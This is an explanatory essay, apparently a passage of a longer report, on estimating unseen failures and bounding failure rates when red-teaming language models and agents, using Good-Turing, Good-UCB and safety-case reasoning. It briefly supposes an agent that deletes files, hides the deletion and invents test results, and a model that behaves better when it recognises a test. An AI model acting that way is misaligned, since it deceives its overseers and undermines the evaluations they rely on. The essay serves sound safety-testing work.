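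The method of attack would also have to stay the same. Security researchers who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk replied that a better fuzzer can cut the cost of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues' paraphrases showed that the same is true of language models. Once a tenfold increase in spending on one method finds only a few more failures, a new method is probably a better use of the money.

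### Searches that learn, and discoveries that come together

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every sample comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers break this assumption by saving the inputs that reach new code and building later inputs from them. The chance of triggering a particular bug then rises during the campaign, which researchers call *adaptive bias*. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in such campaigns. A tester who trusts these estimators may stop too early, when the campaign would need to be orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. This result is more worrying than Böhme's 2018 result, which also came from an adaptive fuzzer. The 2021 paper proposes new estimators that account for the bias.

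An attacker model that learns from the target's replies creates the same problem. Suppose that, of the 12 kinds of failure the red team saw only once, four came from the first 9,000 samples and eight from the last 1,000, after the attacker had improved. The estimate for the whole run is 0.12%, but the improved attacker is finding new kinds in about 0.8% of its samples. The tester can remove this bias by freezing the attacker before drawing the second batch with it. The result applies to the frozen attacker, and one that keeps learning may find more.

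*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, describes how the Good-Turing estimate can also be too high. One run of a program executes many code elements, and some can run only after others. In the paper's illustration, the 100th run enters a large, unexplored part of the program, and the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. This raises the Good-Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

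Their solution is to count the runs that contain at least one element seen only once, instead of counting the elements. The illustration has three such runs, so the estimate is 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the standard estimate's. A tester who stopped once the estimated risk fell below a threshold would also have wasted about a seventh as much testing time.

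The correction makes no difference if each answer shows at most one kind of failure. But an agent might delete a file, hide the deletion and invent a test result in a single run. If the 12 kinds of failure that the red team saw only once all came from seven runs, the correction would lower the estimate from 0.12% to 0.07%. An attacker that learns makes the estimate too low and clustered failures make it too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

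### What counts as one kind

A fuzzer can identify a code path exactly, but a red team has to decide which of a language model's failures count as the same kind, and that choice can determine the estimate. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini attacked the same vulnerable system 100 times and took 98 different paths. At least 96 of these paths must have occurred only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run takes a new path is at least 96%. If the tester instead groups the runs only by whether the attack fully succeeded, which it did in 56% of them, neither outcome occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new outcome is zero.

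The tester should decide how to group failures into kinds before sampling, because merging a few rare kinds afterwards can make the estimate look much better. A developer might sensibly count two failures as the same kind if the same repair would stop both.

False alarms can also inflate the number of failure kinds seen once, because a harmless answer that the judge flags may resemble none of the real failures. Even an accurate judge could raise enough false alarms in 10,000 samples to explain most of the 12 kinds seen once, so an expert should check each of them.

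### Dividing samples among several sources

Red teams often have several sources of probes, such as two attacker models and a collection of human-written attacks. Bubeck and colleagues studied how to divide requests among sources to find as many different items as possible. They originally wanted to find the faults that could bring down a power grid when there is time to simulate only some of the candidates.

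Their rule, *Good-UCB*, starts with one request to each source. After that, it always picks the source with the highest value of

f₁/n + C·√(ln(4t)/n).

Here n is the number of requests to that source so far, t is the current step across all sources, and f₁ is the number of items that this source has returned exactly once and no other source has returned. The second term is larger for sources with few requests, whose estimates are still uncertain, and C scales it.

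Suppose three sources have each supplied 1,000 samples and produced 2, 9 and 4 kinds of failure seen exactly once. The estimated chances that the next sample from each source will show a new kind of failure are 0.2%, 0.9% and 0.4%, so the next sample should come from the second source. As that source's failures repeat, its estimate falls, and sampling should switch when another source has a higher estimate. A source's success rate would be a poor guide, because an attacker that succeeds 30% of the time with the same trick finds no new kinds of failure. Jones and colleagues also used a forecast to choose between two attacker models, but they were looking for the single most effective query.

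Bubeck and colleagues show that dividing requests equally among sources can be wasteful. Suppose dangerous items make up 16% of what one source can produce and 2% of what each of two others can, and the aim is to reduce the missing mass of each source to 1%. In the limit of very large sources, equal division takes twice as many requests as the best strategy, while Good-UCB takes close to the fewest possible. This result assumes that the sources share no dangerous items, are equally large and produce all their items with equal probability. Good-UCB also did well in experiments that broke these assumptions.

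Rare failures are a harder case. One of the proofs uses a C of about 4.2, which makes the second term about 0.4 for each source in the example. The estimates differ by less than 0.01, so the rule would divide the samples almost equally. To avoid this, a red team would have to choose a much smaller C, for which that proof gives no guarantee.

### Unseen failures in red-teaming research

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to use Good-Turing or Good-UCB to estimate or search for unseen kinds of failure when red teaming a language model. The closest work estimates other things. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of Good-Turing to estimate how much a model knows beyond what its answers have shown. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies species estimators to the brands and websites that appear in repeated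 answers. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites VSAT, a method for estimating how complete a security audit is when a language model audits a web application rather than being tested itself. VSAT uses *capture-recapture*, which infers how much several searches have missed from how much their findings overlap.

The coverage and diversity measures in red-teaming papers describe only the failures already found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six preset threat categories a test reached. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures how evenly the confirmed failures are spread over categories, using a score that approaches 1 when all the categories are equally common. A test that found three kinds of failure equally often could score 1 even if it had missed 50 others.

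Comparing the number of kinds of failure found in different models is also risky. *ProbeLLM* (2026) sorted failures into clusters and found that models with higher error rates had more clusters (correlation 0.864). It concludes that these models tend to fail in more varied ways. But a model that fails more often supplies more failures to sort, which would produce more clusters even if every model had the same underlying weaknesses. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which compares the variety of claims that models make, handles this problem better. It estimates what share of each model's claims the sample has captured, then trims the more complete samples to match the completeness of the least complete one before comparing them.

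## What a fixed budget can guarantee

If a tester spends the whole budget without seeing a failure, what they can claim depends on what the tests covered. *Coverage* can mean four things.

| Coverage of | Claim | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| One probe's samples | This probe's failure probability is below a limit | Independent samples, an unchanged target, a valid stopping rule and a judge that catches failures |
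| A population of prompts | The average failure rate over this population is below a limit | The same, plus a random draw of prompts from the population |
| Kinds of failure | The next sample is unlikely to show a new kind of failure | Random draws from one fixed source, and kinds defined before sampling |
| Attack strategies | No adversary can make the model fail | Some reason, other than samples, to rule out the strategies nobody tried |

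Claims about a population of prompts are often wrong because the test prompts come from a different population. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model fails only on prompts that users send constantly but the test almost never includes. A test that finds no failures then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

Kaur also compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a score based on shared vocabulary, prompts within the collections had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real messages. This gap is expected because most people don't ask chatbots for anything harmful, but it means that finding no failures on AdvBench doesn't bound the failure rate in ordinary use. Whether AdvBench resembles real attacks is unknown, because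 no large public collection of real attacks exists.

### Why samples can't cover every strategy

Suppose a model fails only when the prompt contains one particular string of ten lowercase letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so a test of a billion random ones has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. The tester would correctly conclude that the average failure rate is tiny, but an adversary who knows the string, perhaps because they planted it in the training data, would succeed on the first attempt. Testing every ten-letter string at one cent each would cost about $1.4 trillion, and could still miss a trigger of a different length.

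Most jailbreaks are easier to find than a password, but they pose the same difficulty. A bound on an average applies only to future prompts from the same source, so it may not hold for prompts that adversaries choose.

Adaptive red teaming gives better evidence about adversaries than random prompts do. Kaur counts each adaptive campaign as a single trial. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. It would be nine times as likely to find nothing on the acceptable model as on the unsafe one. If random prompts caused failures 0.1% of the time on the unsafe model and 0.05% on the acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 samples without a failure to shift the odds as far. But if the campaign broke the acceptable model 85% of the time, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to find nothing on that model as on the unsafe one.

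These rates are invented for illustration. To measure the 90%, a tester has to run the same campaign on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The measured rate would also be too optimistic if the target recognised the test and behaved better during it. As with a passed audit, the result covers only adversaries who work in a similar way to the tester.

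### Three budgets

The next table shows how high the failure rate could still be, at 95% confidence, after a test with no failures. It is based on assumed costs of $0.01 per graded chat sample and $5 per agent run.

| | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat samples | 100,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Average rate, with a new random prompt for every sample | 0.003% | 0.00003% | 0.0000003% |
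| Any one of 1,000 prompts, with equal samples of each | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| All 1,000 prompts together | 9.4% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Agent runs | 200 | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Average rate, with a new random scenario for every run | 1.5% | 0.015% | 0.00015% |

The bounds for individual prompts are much weaker than those for the average, but they are the relevant ones if an attacker can pick the worst prompt.

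These prices leave out the cost of writing probes. Random user messages cost almost nothing, but 200 agent scenarios would cost $240,000 at $1,200 each, the price assumed earlier for a day's work. Running the same 200 scenarios more times may not lower the bound. If every run of a scenario ends the same way, running each one 100 times costs $100,000 and leaves the bound at 1.5%.

ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion messages a day, a figure Liu and colleagues use to explain why rare failures matter. At that volume, a failure rate of 0.003% would produce 75,000 failures a day. The upper limit would be 750 a day with the $100,000 test and seven or eight with the $10 million test. All three numbers are upper limits, not estimates of how many failures would occur.

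The message count is also from mid-2025, when ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. By the end of July 2026 OpenAI had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer message count. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing guide, still lists 2.5 billion as the latest official figure. If messages grew in step with users, the total would now be about 3.6 billion a day, and 0.003% of that is about 107,000. The total may be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it.

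### An attacker with the same budget

If a model's failure probability is exactly at the zero-failure bound for n samples, an attacker who makes n attempts of the same kind has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that finds no failures in n samples therefore does not rule out this level of risk.

To hold an attacker who makes N attempts to a 5% chance of success, the failure probability has to be below about 0.051/N. Showing this with 95% confidence takes

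n ≈ 3/(0.051/N) ≈ 58N

clean samples. The tester has to outspend the attacker 58 to one. By this standard, the 100,000 samples that $1,000 buys protect against only about 1,700 attempts. Matching the 5.7 million attempts in Gray Swan's public contest would take about 333 million clean samples, or $3.3 million. That calculation generously assumes that the attackers' attempts come from the same source as the tester's.

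Attackers can also concentrate their money on one prompt. A tester who spends $1,000 on 1,000 prompts draws 100 samples from each, so a prompt that never failed in testing could still fail 3% of the time. An attacker who picked that prompt would have a 95% chance of success within 100 attempts, which would cost $1.

The 95% is the worst case that the test leaves open. To get a forecast instead, the tester has to start with a *prior*, a statement of how plausible each failure probability was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the chance that the next m samples are clean after n clean ones is

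(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

For m = n, this is just over 50%, so a tester who has seen 100,000 clean samples can be only about 50% confident that the next 100,000 will all be clean. For 95% confidence, m can be only about one nineteenth of n, or about 5,300 samples here. The uniform prior is pessimistic, since few people would think a modern chatbot is as likely to fail 90% of the time as 1% of the time. But the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near zero and near one, raises the 50% only to about 71%.

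### The same limit in aircraft and reactors

Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear reactors also face this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same even odds for running time. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer has no other evidence, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By this reasoning, an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds on a billion more.

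In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

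Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends for six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

Backup systems help less than they seem to. If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and the majority decides the output, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion if the versions fail independently. In a well-known experiment, researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it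 too. The same is true of a filter in front of a language model. If the model and the filter each miss 1% of attacks, together they would miss 0.01% if they failed independently, but the full 1% if the same attacks beat both.

Chat samples are much cheaper than flight hours, and a developer can draw millions at once. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that fast computers have also made very long simulated software tests feasible. The main doubts then shift to the test equipment and the *oracle*, the program that decides whether an output is correct. For a red team, the oracle is the judge. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of clean samples, a billion of them would produce a million false alarms. Reviewing those at $5 each would cost $5 million, half of the largest budget in the table.

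Littlewood and Strigini argue that whether testing can feasibly support a claim depends on the level of confidence required, the system being tested and the technology available. They reject a common reading of the 1993 paper, that it set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

### Evidence that testing can't supply

If testing alone can't support a claim, other evidence is needed, such as the developer's record. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all of its n previous uses, an observer with no other evidence should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After six safe models, that is 87.5%. They also found that combining a good record with a long test without failures adds some confidence, but not orders of magnitude. An engineer who tests a system for 1,000 hours can claim a median of a million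 hours before failure only if they more or less fully believed that claim before the test.

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make, so testers need fewer samples. If a provider could hold each attacker to 100 attempts, testers would need about 5,800 clean samples per prompt under the 58-to-one rule, which would cost $58. But a limit on each account may not hold each attacker to 100 attempts, since one person may open 1,000 accounts.

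Another approach is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. In 1993, British guidelines for nuclear power did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its tests, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that makes such combinations easier to assess, in which a complex system is paired with one so simple that it may contain no faults. The chance that both fail on the same demand is then at most the probability that the complex system fails times the probability that the simple one contains a fault.

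For an AI agent, the simple system could be a permission check that blocks deletions. If the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in 1.5% of runs, and an assessor is 99% sure that the check has no faults, the chance that a forbidden deletion gets through is at most 0.015% per run. Establishing the same limit by testing the agent alone would take 20,000 clean runs and cost $100,000. A second language model used as a monitor wouldn't qualify, because nobody could be 99% sure that it never makes a mistake. It may still stop many failures, but assessors would have to measure how many by testing it on the attacks that get past the first model.

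Monitoring real use also provides evidence about how often a model fails. One percent of ChatGPT's traffic for one day is about 25 million messages. If a judge graded all of them and found no failures, the failure rate for ordinary use would be below 0.000012%, or fewer than about 300 failures a day at full scale. Grading them would cost at most $250,000 at the price assumed here. However, any failures in such a trial would happen to real users, and a serious attacker might wait for the full release.

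### Test counts in safety cases

A *safety case* combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established method, Assurance 2.0, to advanced AI and examines how confidence in the parts of the argument translates into confidence in the main claim. One common form of safety case is the *inability argument*, which holds that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm.

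Drawing more samples may add little to an assessor's overall confidence. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in a bound from a clean test, 90% confident that the test prompts resemble real use, and 90% confident that the judge has no blind spot. The chance that at least one of these is wrong is at most 25%, so the assessor can be at least 75% confident in the whole argument. Drawing 2.3 times as many samples would raise the 95% to 99.9% for the same bound, but the overall minimum would rise only to 79.9%. Spending the money on the prompts or the judge would do more good.

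Kaur proposes setting the number of samples by how bad each kind of wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, a test with no failures has to be 100 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one fails half as often, 915 samples are enough. If the unsafe model fails only 0.01% of the time and the acceptable one still fails half as often, the test needs 92,097 samples, which would cost $921 for chats and $460,000 for agent runs.

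Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the feasible maximum and concludes that tests that find no failures can't certify a model against the rarest harms. That limit looks low for chats, since 100,000 samples cost only $1,000 at these prices. It is more realistic for agent runs or for the number of truly different prompts.

Developers' published results rarely contain enough detail for such calculations. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. None reported how strongly the trials depended on each other. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 shows why these counts and the dependence between trials matter. It reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal, but Anthropic drew five responses per prompt. Those four prompts could account for 4 to 20 of the 1,640 responses,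 so the failure rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

The older aviation safety guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could show with enough confidence that software had met one. It relied on good practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

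Kaur proposes a reporting template. For each category of harm, the developer would state what counts as one trial, how many trials it ran, how many failed, how strongly the trials were related, and what upper bound on the failure rate follows. If a harm may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, the developer would say so and name the other evidence it relies on.
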